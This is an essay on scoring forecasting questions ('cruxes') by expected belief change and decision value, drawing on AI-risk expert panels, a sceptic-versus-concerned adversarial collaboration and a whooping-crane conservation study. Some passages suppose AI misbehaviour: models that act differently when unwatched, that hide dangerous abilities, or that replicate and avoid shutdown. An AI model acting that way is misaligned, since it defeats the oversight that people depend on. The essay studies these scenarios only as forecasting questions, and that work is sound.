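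On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific protections. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. If organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, both estimates fell to 12%, and five risks remained above 10%.

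"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Two experts could both say 20% even if one imagined a pandemic and the other an expensive cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues also point out that they ranked perceived danger and did not ask how tractable each risk was. A risk can top their list even if no feasible study would help anyone decide what to do about it.

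The experts' comparison of the two scenarios could still help with a decision. It implies that pragmatic efforts would prevent a little under half of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities, and the formula for a precaution's threshold requires an estimate of the share of the harm that the precaution would prevent. But the experts had only a one-sentence description of the efforts and may have imagined quite different policies.

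The study also helps decide which disagreements belong in a ranking. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle resolve it, and disagreement about who is responsible largely normative. For example, whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm done by other firms' AI agents depends on how one assigns blame along a supply chain, so more data on those agents might not help settle the dispute.

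Both teams could have come much closer to ranking cruxes by asking a follow-up question such as "What would your rating be if you learned that monitoring reliably catches sabotage?" and then asking how likely that finding was.

### Why group medians don't fit the formula

The Forecasting Research Institute collects conditional forecasts about AI risk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) introduced its panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make new forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass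 the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

Whether progress will be rapid looks like an excellent crux, and published forecasts allow a tentative calculation of its score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median unconditional forecast as 5%. An earlier summary, *Introducing LEAP*, put the average expert's chance of rapid progress at 23% and of slow progress at 28%, although one commenter argued that it had misreported these answers. That leaves 49% for something in between, where the risk would have to be about 4.4% for the overall risk to average 5%. The expected belief change would then be 0.012 bits, or 4.2% of the maximum.

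Unfortunately, this may not be close to any real expert's score, or to the average of their scores. Each median can come from a different person. Here are three invented experts whose forecasts are all coherent:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if not | Current risk | Expected belief change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0.010 |
| Expert 2 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 0.005 |
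| Expert 3 | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% | 0.028 |
| Calculated from the medians | 50% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 0.009 |

The medians fail the coherence check, because an even chance of 10% or 5% averages 7.5%, not 6%. They also give a score of 0.009, while the experts' own scores average 0.014. Someone who saw only the medians might think the experts had contradicted themselves, or that the question was less informative than it is.

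The solution is to score each person before summarising the group, as the conditional trees study did. The institute did this when it estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk. It divided each expert's estimate of AI risk by that expert's estimate of total risk, then took the median, which was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. To score rapid progress as a crux, it would need to calculate a score from each expert's scenario probabilities and forecasts, then summarise those scores.

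### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast reflects what the condition implies about the world as well as what it causes, so the gap between 2% and 10% doesn't necessarily measure how much danger rapid progress would cause. Many of the panel's forecasters argued that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. But rapid progress is also more likely if governments have chosen not to intervene, and their inaction might raise the risk for other reasons.

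A conditional forecast can make a protective law look harmful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will prove hard to control. If it does, governments have a 60% chance of passing a strict licensing law, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the law and 10% with it. If AI proves manageable, the chance of the law is only 10%, and the risk is 1% without it and 0.5% with it. The law halves the risk in both cases. Yet someone who learns only that the law has passed should forecast a 6.2% risk, compared with 2.9% if it has not. The law's passage is evidence that AI is hard to control, and that evidence raises the forecast by more than the law's protection lowers it.

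A ranking needs both conditional and causal forecasts. Conditional forecasts are right for calculating expected belief change, because learning that a law has passed is evidence about the risk. In this example, the conditional forecasts are 6.2% if the law passes and 2.9% if it doesn't. A government deciding whether to pass the law needs a causal forecast of what each option would do. The risk is 2.4% if it passes the law regardless of how AI turns out, and 4.8% if it never passes the law. If the government used the conditional forecasts instead, it would reject a law that halves the risk.

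Interviewers can reduce the confusion by asking experts to compare two worlds that are identical until the day of the vote. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a more systematic approach, which builds a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the example above, it was enough to separate the cases where AI is hard to control from those where it is manageable. A real policy question might involve ten yes-or-no background facts like this, which make 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a human panel to forecast, but an AI model could do it.

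### Forecasts from AI models

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. But most ForecastBench questions are about whether something will happen, and judging a crux requires forecasts of what would follow if it did.

Alexander spoke to the institute's researchers in November 2026. About a year earlier, they had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because the models didn't fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but wouldn't guess how the models compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark was a few months away. The institute is also testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload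 a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes conditional forecasts by AI models on a dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which updates weekly. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. At launch in September 2026, the four models' median forecast of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

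The models also forecast how capable the best AI system would be six months later. When each assumed an outcome at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42. If we use that factor for the more capable half of outcomes, the factor for the less capable half should be about 0.58, so that the two average to 1. Checks like this take little effort with a model, since it can answer a dozen versions of the same question without fatigue.

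For now, the developer could use AI models to make a first pass through a long list of cruxes and flag incoherent answers. It would be unwise to let them decide the order of the top cruxes, at least until the new benchmark shows how well they handle conditional questions. Agreement among four models may also be weaker evidence than agreement among four people, because the models have probably learned from much of the same text.

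### When nobody really knows

Some critics think numbers like these are too weak to use, whoever supplies them. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) distinguishes topics that experts can make informed predictions about from topics that nobody can, and human extinction from AI could easily be in the second group.

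*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while the other two are blank. A probability of 1/3 for rolling a star is reasonable, but you can be sure of only one star in six. Lohn calls this 1/6 the *belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The *plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome, which is 4/6 here because you know only two sides are blank. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance.

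Lohn applies this to the sceptics and concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project, who forecast a 0.1% and 25% chance of extinction by 2100, respectively. Mathematically, both groups could have the same 0.05% belief that there will be a catastrophe. The sceptics might be about 50% certain that there won't be one, while the concerned group is almost entirely ignorant. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that the groups' actual arguments suggest they also disagree about the evidence for one.

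The distinction matters because a study can reduce only ignorance. If you had seen all six sides of a die and two had stars, the probability of rolling a star would also be 1/3, but looking at the die again wouldn't change it. If three sides were unseen and each had a one-in-three chance of a star, turning one over would change the probability to about 44% if it had a star or 28% if it was blank. A ranking already accounts for this difference because it uses the forecast given each possible answer as well as the current forecast.

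Belief and plausibility are harder to use for the decision. Lohn combines the judgments of two experts, one 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain there won't be one, the other 20% and 80%. One standard rule puts belief and plausibility both at 4.2%. Another treats the experts' conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. With a threshold of 10%, the first result favours a release and the second is inconclusive. Lohn concedes that the measures may be no more accurate than probabilities and says the main aim is to understand and communicate risk better. It makes sense to ask experts Lohn's two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome, and to treat their probabilities as less certain when both answers are "weak", but the developer still needs probabilities to compare its options.

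Overconfidence threatens the ranking more directly, because forecasters who underestimate their chance of being badly wrong will usually also underestimate the value of learning the answer. Hammitt and Shlyakhter compared 382 forecasts of US energy demand in 1990 with actual demand. They assumed quadratic loss, which makes the value of a perfect answer equal to the average squared error. That value was 668 times what the forecasters' stated ranges implied under a normal distribution, and still about 15 times as large without the 67 worst misses.

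Overconfidence can also make an answer seem more valuable than it is. In one of Hammitt and Shlyakhter's examples, the choice is between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble worth 1 − x², which is better than the safe option only if x is between −1 and 1. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 4, the safe option is the better choice, and learning x is worth 1/6. Somebody who wrongly thinks x must lie between −2 and 2 would also choose the safe option, but would value learning x at 1/3, because they overestimate the chance that the answer will favour the gamble. Multiplying every score by the same correction for overconfidence could therefore make some scores less accurate.

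It is better to vary the inputs and see which parts of the ranking stay the same. In the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, as O'Hagan describes it, analysts start with a quick best estimate and a likely range for every quantity. They then vary each quantity across its range and run a full elicitation only for those that noticeably change the result. Experts' ranges often miss the true value, so the developer should use wider ranges than its experts give.

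In this example, the current risk stays at 6%, and the forecast after a "no" follows from the coherence rule. The other inputs can vary together, including the decision threshold, which ranges from 9% to 11%.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Expected belief change (bits) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: source of the good behaviour | 45–55% | 7–9% | 0.001–0.015 | 0 |
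| B: incapable of serious harm | 30–40% | 0–1% | 0.018–0.046 | 0–0.6 |
| C: misbehaves when unwatched | 2–10% | 15–30% | 0.002–0.050 | 0.08–2.1 |

B always scores higher than A on expected belief change, and C always scores higher than A on decision value, even though some of the inputs vary by a factor of five. The developer can drop A from its shortlist for this release, unless it plans to study A and B together. C could rank first or last on expected belief change, so its position there means very little.

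The decision values of B and C also overlap, but only when the threshold is below 10%. At 10% or above, B has no decision value anywhere in its range, so C always ranks higher. The developer should therefore ask its chief executive how bad an unsafe release would be compared with a cancelled release before paying for another round with the experts.

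## Which questions would move people who disagree about AI risk

While the experts a developer consults might differ by a few percentage points, people who argue publicly about AI risk can give estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds. An answer that would alarm one of these people may not matter to another. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups that disagreed this widely and asked which answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues described the results in March 2024, and a version later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

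### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would move each side. Half of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. In an earlier forecasting tournament, they had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The team began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the team chose the two groups for their disagreement, an average across all 22 participants would not show what experts in general believe.

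The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays under one million or world output stays under $1 trillion a year.

The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each one had a video call with a member of the other group, and the pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

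The sceptics' median forecast rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes were not all due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

One sceptic raised a forecast tenfold, though only to 0.00001%, by applying the consistency rule for conditional forecasts. The sceptic had guessed that events in the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing the forecast, almost certainly upwards.

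Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a closing survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out one exception. The sceptics' description left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

Such small movements may be fairly normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked about their own adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

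### What would change each group's mind

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The team turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and wrote four more that took about an hour. All but one were due to resolve by 2030. The table shows each group's median chance of a "yes" and median percent of maximum for some of the questions.

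| Question | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: percent of maximum | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2% | <0.01% |
| Evaluators find AI can replicate and avoid shutdown (ten-minute version) | 40% | 1.74% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Alignment is solved in principle | 5% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.01% |
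| Same evaluator question (one-hour version) | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters become worried | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect extinction-level technology | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0.45% |
| Experts in other fields expect power-seeking | 50% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The concerned group's top question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their probability of an AI catastrophe had halved. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. Each group's best question was about people who already thought like them. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that this is less because the groups defer to these people than because of the evidence they expect would lie behind a change of mind. If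 people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. One sceptic said that the alignment researchers thought so differently that their change of mind would matter only if they had good reasons for it.

The evaluator question is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, will conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The team asked two versions of it, which take up two of the concerned group's top five places. The longer version also counts a finding by any similar project, which should have made a "yes" more likely, yet the concerned group's median probability was 25%, compared with 40% for the shorter version. Differences of this size between questions therefore shouldn't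 be taken too seriously.

The team tested the rankings by repeatedly drawing random samples of 11 from the participants, in which the same person could appear more than once. The question about alignment researchers nearly always stayed near the top for the concerned group. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

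The sceptics' ranking also depends on the measure. The evaluator question ranks second by percent of maximum but eighth by median expected belief change. When a starting forecast is extremely low, dividing by the maximum can turn a tiny belief change into a large percentage, and two sceptics started at 0.000001% or less.

Participants' own best questions scored higher than the group favourites, with a median score of 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. People within a group evidently had different cruxes. But the highest of more than 30 rough scores tends to be one inflated by error, so these figures are probably too high.

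### The question at 50% that would change nothing

The question tagged "Other fields IC" would have ranked first if the concerned group had ordered the 2030 questions by the size of the uncertainty. IC stands for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. The question concerns a hypothetical poll of 100 evolutionary biologists, complex-systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists, with results due at the start of 2030. It resolves "yes" if at least 40 agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue these intermediate goals.

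The median concerned participant gave this question a 50% chance, so its entropy was one bit, the maximum, but the median expected belief change was zero. The question about alignment researchers was the most informative of the 2030 questions for this group, yet it would have tied for fifteenth in a ranking by uncertainty.

Both groups listed instrumental convergence among the main arguments for concern, but they didn't expect to learn anything about it from a poll of anthropologists and biologists. Another question was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. The concerned group gave that a 65% chance, and the question also had a median score of zero. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on who judged them.

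Some questions scored well even though a "yes" was very unlikely. The sceptics gave the evaluator question a 1% chance of a "yes", which is only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, but it ranked second on their list. The concerned group gave a 5% chance that alignment would be solved in principle. That question ranked highly for them because a "yes" would have lowered their median forecast to 2%.

### Measuring whether two people would agree more

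The project also scored each question by its value of discrimination, the measure used earlier to judge double cruxes. Let a and b be two people's forecasts on the ultimate question. Their disagreement is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

Each term is what one person would gain, in logarithmic score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For a yes-or-no question, the sum simplifies to

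J(a, b) = (a − b) × log₂(odds of a / odds of b)

where the odds of a are a / (1 − a). If a₁ and b₁ are the forecasts after a "yes" and a₀ and b₀ the forecasts after a "no", then

value of discrimination = J(a, b) − g × J(a₁, b₁) − (1 − g) × J(a₀, b₀)

Here g is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes", with odds equal to the square root of the product of their odds. Dividing the result by J(a, b) gives the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove.

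Rosenberg and colleagues calculated this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The evaluator question did best. One of its two versions was the top 2030 question for 49 pairs, and the one-hour version reduced the median pair's disagreement by 5.35%.

| | Chance of "yes" | Forecast now | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
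| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The compromise chance of a "yes" is 22.2%. Their disagreement is 1.64 bits now, and would be 2.31 bits after a "yes" and 1.33 bits after a "no". Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average is 1.55 bits, about 5% less than now. The report applies a 5.35% reduction to the original gap of 22.7 points to get 21.48 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points.

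Blake's view would hardly change with either answer. A "yes" would widen the disagreement between Blake and Yael, but a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael, so their views should converge on average.

Yael, who gives a "yes" a 31.5% chance, would expect the gap to average 22.7 points after the answer, the same as now. Blake, who gives it a 15% chance, would expect 20.9 points. All of the expected convergence comes from Blake being more confident than Yael that the evaluators will find nothing.

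If two people have coherent forecasts and give a "yes" the same chance, the value of discrimination can't be positive. Each person's current forecast is the average of their forecasts after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by the chance of each answer, so both people use the same weights. Because Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex, the divergence between their current forecasts is never greater than the weighted average of the divergences between their updated ones. A study can be expected to reduce a disagreement only if the two sides predict different results, so it makes sense to ask for their predictions before funding a study meant to bring them together.

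### Why an answer can widen the gap

The question about alignment researchers was the most informative 2030 question for the concerned group, and also the one that would most increase disagreement between the groups. The median pair for this question was Riley, from the concerned group, and Claire, a sceptic. Riley's forecast of 30% would fall to 15% if the researchers halved theirs and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire's forecast of 0.0000001% wouldn't change either way.

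Riley gave a "yes" a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, so the compromise between them was 4.8%. The measure therefore gives about 95% of the weight to a "no", an answer that would make Riley more worried. On average, their disagreement would grow by 10.33%.

Other questions follow the same pattern. The table shows group medians, so the forecasts don't average back exactly to the group's current one.

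| Question | Chance of "yes" (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned forecast after "yes" / "no" | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 2.11% |
| AI efficiency jumps a hundredfold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23% | 1.43% |
| Alignment is solved in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | −1.95% |
| US adopts four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% / 15% | 20% / 23% | −7.10% |
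| Alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | −10.33% |

The sceptics' forecasts barely move in most of these cases, so whether the groups converge depends on how the concerned group's forecasts move. The groups should converge on questions where a "no" would be reassuring, such as whether there will be a war, and move apart where a "no" would be worrying, such as whether there will be new policies. The sceptics are more confident of a "no" on both kinds of question. The exception is the solution to alignment, where the two groups' medians were equal but the typical pair would still disagree slightly more.

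An answer can also divide people who started out on the same side. One of the hour-long questions was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It had the highest score of any question for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum. But five members thought such growth would be a bad sign, and six thought it would be a good one. Vincent's forecast would rise from 30% to 60%, on the reasoning that AI this useful is probably also powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella's would fall from 10% to 1%. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so to Stella a "yes" would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Such growth would widen the gap between their forecasts from 20 percentage points to 59.

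The evaluator question caused a similar split, although it did the most to bring the groups together. Five concerned participants would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 points after a "yes". But Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to do these things would hide its abilities, so one that displayed them was probably aligned.

### Why no question did much

Removing 5% of a disagreement isn't much for a project that looked specifically for questions of this kind. One possible reason is that evidence from the 2020s reveals little about 2100. The groups' long-range forecasts lend this some support. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave fairly similar chances that extinction, the loss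 of half the population or a collapse in wellbeing would eventually happen, but disagreed more about when.

| AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

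But distance in time can't be the whole explanation. Someone who expects AI to take over by 2045 should have quite different expectations for 2030 than someone who expects it in 2450. The two groups' forecasts did differ, at 40% and 1% for the quick version of the evaluator question.

The sceptics' very low forecasts also limit how far they can expect to move, which is why their belief changes were small in absolute terms. As a percentage of the maximum, though, the sceptics' personal best questions scored higher than the concerned group's.

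The project may have missed the best questions. The Forecasting Research Institute overstates its case when it doubts that any single question could do much for people this far apart, reasoning that if one existed, they would already disagree less. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, in which one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't, but the first gives the explosion a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether the explosion happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

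A question can move people who disagree about AI risk only if the two sides expect different answers and agree on what each answer would mean. The evaluator question met the first condition but not the second. After a "yes" to the one-hour version, the median forecasts would still be 25% and 1%.

More precise wording might help with the second condition. When asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, a worried person may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures something that only technically counts. The two might react the same way to the same event but give different forecasts because they are imagining different events. A follow-up study could test this cheaply by describing one specific incident to both groups and asking for their forecasts again.

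The remaining explanation is that the groups reason differently about more than AI. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% risk and the second a 97% risk. No single finding by 2030 would show which list to start from. This argument was also missing from the sceptics' summary, so the two groups may have understood each other less well than the survey suggests.

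Rosenberg and colleagues call this a difference in worldview, and say the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the online summary pointed out that this would be a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusted such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer. The project didn't test participants on other subjects, so it can't settle this. Its forecasts do show that the groups disagreed about both what evidence would emerge and what it would mean.

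### Weak points in the numbers

The participants gave three numbers for each question, and the team calculated the forecast after a "no" from the consistency rule:

v₀ = (u − c × v₁) / (1 − c)

This makes the scores of people with low forecasts very sensitive to their forecast after a "yes". Suppose a sceptic's current forecast is 0.1% and the chance of a "yes" is 5%. If the forecast after a "yes" is 1%, the question scores about 10% of the maximum. If it is 1.9%, the score is about 34%. At 2%, the implied forecast after a "no" is zero, so a higher forecast after a "yes" is impossible.

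The team asked participants to revise impossible answers and dropped the six sets that stayed impossible. It also dropped seven sets that implied a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% after a "no", treating them as mistakes. The 13 dropped sets were only 2% of the 647, but four concerned whether superforecasters would become worried, the sceptics' top question. Asking participants directly for their forecast after a "no" would have shown whether they believed what their other answers implied.

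Participants also revised their current forecasts during the project, according to *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code. One person's scores on two questions may therefore have different starting points. For example, Yael's current forecast was 22.9% for the evaluator question and 17.5% for one about robots.

More time to think could even reverse the direction in which a forecast moved. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median forecast if the answer were "yes" was 37%, up from 25%. In the one-hour version, it was 17%. One participant would have moved to 90% and another to 6%.

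The percentages can't be added up, because nobody forecast combinations of answers. If evaluators found that AI could replicate itself, AI would also be more likely to be writing and deploying its own software, so adding the percentages for those two questions would partly count the same information twice. Other answers could be worth more together than their separate values added up, as the answers to questions A and B were for the developer's release decision.

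### Which of these questions anyone could study

Each group's top question was about what other people will think in 2030, which no experiment can settle in advance. The question about war between major powers is no easier to settle early, and the one about extinction-level technology is another forecast of superforecasters' opinions. A researcher could instead ask the five alignment researchers what finding would make them halve their forecasts, and then study that.

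The evaluator question is the clearest exception, because an organisation like METR can run tests of this kind. The sceptics may also have undervalued it. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' scores using the concerned group's probability of a "yes" but keeping the sceptics' own reactions to that answer. The sceptics' median expected belief change for the evaluator question rose about 120-fold, moving it from eighth to second by that measure. A funder who thinks the concerned group might be right about what the tests will find should expect the sceptics to learn much more from the tests than the sceptics themselves predict.

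But the question that would most reduce disagreement between the two groups might not change what either group wants to do. The long international pause described earlier was worth supporting if the risk was above 10%. If we assume that the catastrophe in that example is the same as the one in this project, Yael would support the pause whatever the evaluators found, and Blake would oppose it. The concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2% if alignment were solved in principle, and to 6% if the alignment researchers changed their minds. Either result would reverse the group's position on the pause, although both questions are expected to increase disagreement, as measured by the value of discrimination.

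## How other fields rank uncertainties by their effect on decisions

The AI forecasting projects scored questions by how far the answers would move people's beliefs. Conservation biologists, health economists and engineers often score questions by decision value instead, because they usually have a particular choice to make, such as which treatment to give or whether to build a flood basin. The closest precedent for ranking cruxes is from a wildlife refuge in Wisconsin.

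### Why the cranes weren't breeding

In 2001 conservationists began releasing captive-bred whooping cranes, an endangered species, to establish a new migratory population in eastern North America. The adults survived well but hardly bred. By spring 2009, 41 nests with eggs had produced only one chick that lived long enough to fly. Most of the nests seemed to fail because the parents abandoned their eggs, and nobody knew why.

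That March, the manager of Necedah National Wildlife Refuge, where the birds nested, met crane experts for a four-day workshop. Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, describe the procedure:

1. The manager set four goals: more breeding pairs, more fledged chicks per pair, better adult survival and better body condition before migration.
2. The experts listed 34 possible explanations for the failure and voted to keep eight. Each expert then divided 40 points among the eight, and the averages became the weights.
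3. The group designed seven strategies by asking what would help most if each explanation were true.
4. Ten experts predicted how well every strategy would meet every goal under every explanation. They discussed and revised their predictions over three rounds, and the organisers averaged the results.
5. The experts weighted the goals, giving about 60% to fledged chicks, so that each combination of strategy and explanation had a single score between 0 and 1.

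Restoring the refuge's meadows to provide more food had the best average score. The table compares it with the best of the other six strategies under each explanation.

| Explanation | Weight | Score for restoring meadows | Best other strategy | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive parents off the nest | 29.1% | 0.373 | Stop salvaging eggs: 0.589 | 54% |
| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | 0.992 | Drain and burn wetlands: 0.863 | <1% |
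| Birds raised by costumed humans make poor parents | 11.9% | 0.429 | Keep people away: 0.485 | 6% |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | 0.363 | Swap eggs: 0.740 | 32% |
| Birds are too young | 9.4% | 0.735 | Drain and burn wetlands: 0.663 | <1% |
| Too little food on the refuge and elsewhere | 6.6% | 0.792 | Drain and burn wetlands: 0.703 | <1% |
| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | 0.466 | Drain and burn wetlands: 0.405 | <1% |
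| Biologists remove eggs too soon | 4.4% | 0.436 | Swap eggs: 0.662 | 8% |

"Salvaging" means collecting eggs from nests that look abandoned. "Swapping" means replacing eggs with others closer to hatching, so the parents have less time to abandon the nest.

Restoring the meadows scores 0.590 on average. If the manager knew the true explanation and chose the best strategy for it, the average would rise to 0.707. Resolving all the uncertainty would therefore raise the average score by 0.117, or about 20%.

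To value testing each explanation separately, Runge and colleagues imagined a perfect test that would either confirm it or rule it out. If the test confirmed the black fly explanation, the manager would switch from restoring the meadows to ending egg salvage, and gain 0.216. If the test ruled it out, the manager would restore the meadows as planned and gain nothing. The chance of confirmation is 29.1%, so the test is worth 0.063.

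The most likely explanation was also the most valuable to test, but the rankings by likelihood and by value differ after that. A food shortage on the refuge was the second most likely explanation, yet testing it was worth almost nothing because the manager should restore the meadows either way. That was already the plan, and even without a food shortage it would score about 0.47, ahead of 0.39 for the next best strategy. Human disturbance had less than half the weight of the food shortage but accounted for nearly a third of the total value. Because every weight is below 50%, ranking the explanations by uncertainty would give the same order as ranking them by weight, with the food shortage second.

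The least likely of the eight explanations, that biologists removed eggs too soon, had the third-highest value. This casts some doubt on the earlier cut from 34 explanations to eight, because a vote on which explanations are likely can discard an unlikely one that would have changed the plan.

The values also depend on a few odd predictions. If black flies were the problem, the experts expected stopping egg salvage (0.589) to work better than killing flies (0.425). If disturbance were the problem, they expected swapping eggs (0.740) to work far better than keeping people away (0.256). Runge and colleagues couldn't explain some of the predictions about egg swapping, and suspected that tired experts or unclear wording might have produced them. If stopping salvage were no better than killing flies in the first case, the value of testing the fly explanation would fall from 0.063 to 0.015, and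 disturbance would become the most valuable explanation to test. Asking the experts about those two predictions again would have been worthwhile before paying for any fieldwork.

Trying a strategy and watching the results is also a way to learn. The *value of a study* is the decision value of a real study, whose result can be wrong. Health economists call it the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Runge and colleagues found that the manager would learn most from killing flies if the results could be measured precisely, and from stopping egg salvage if they couldn't. In either case, the manager would learn little from restoring the meadows, the best choice on current evidence.

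In spring 2011 and 2012, biologists treated two rivers near whooping crane nests with a bacterium that kills black flies. The International Crane Foundation's *Partnership Study on Nesting Success of Eastern Migratory Whooping Cranes* reports that fly numbers fell significantly. In spring 2013, without treatment, the cranes abandoned 17 of 20 nests within four days, amid dense clouds of flies. Barzen, Converse and colleagues (2018), in *Examination of multiple working hypotheses to address reproductive failure*, found that suppressing the flies doubled the chance of hatching but did not improve reproductive success overall.

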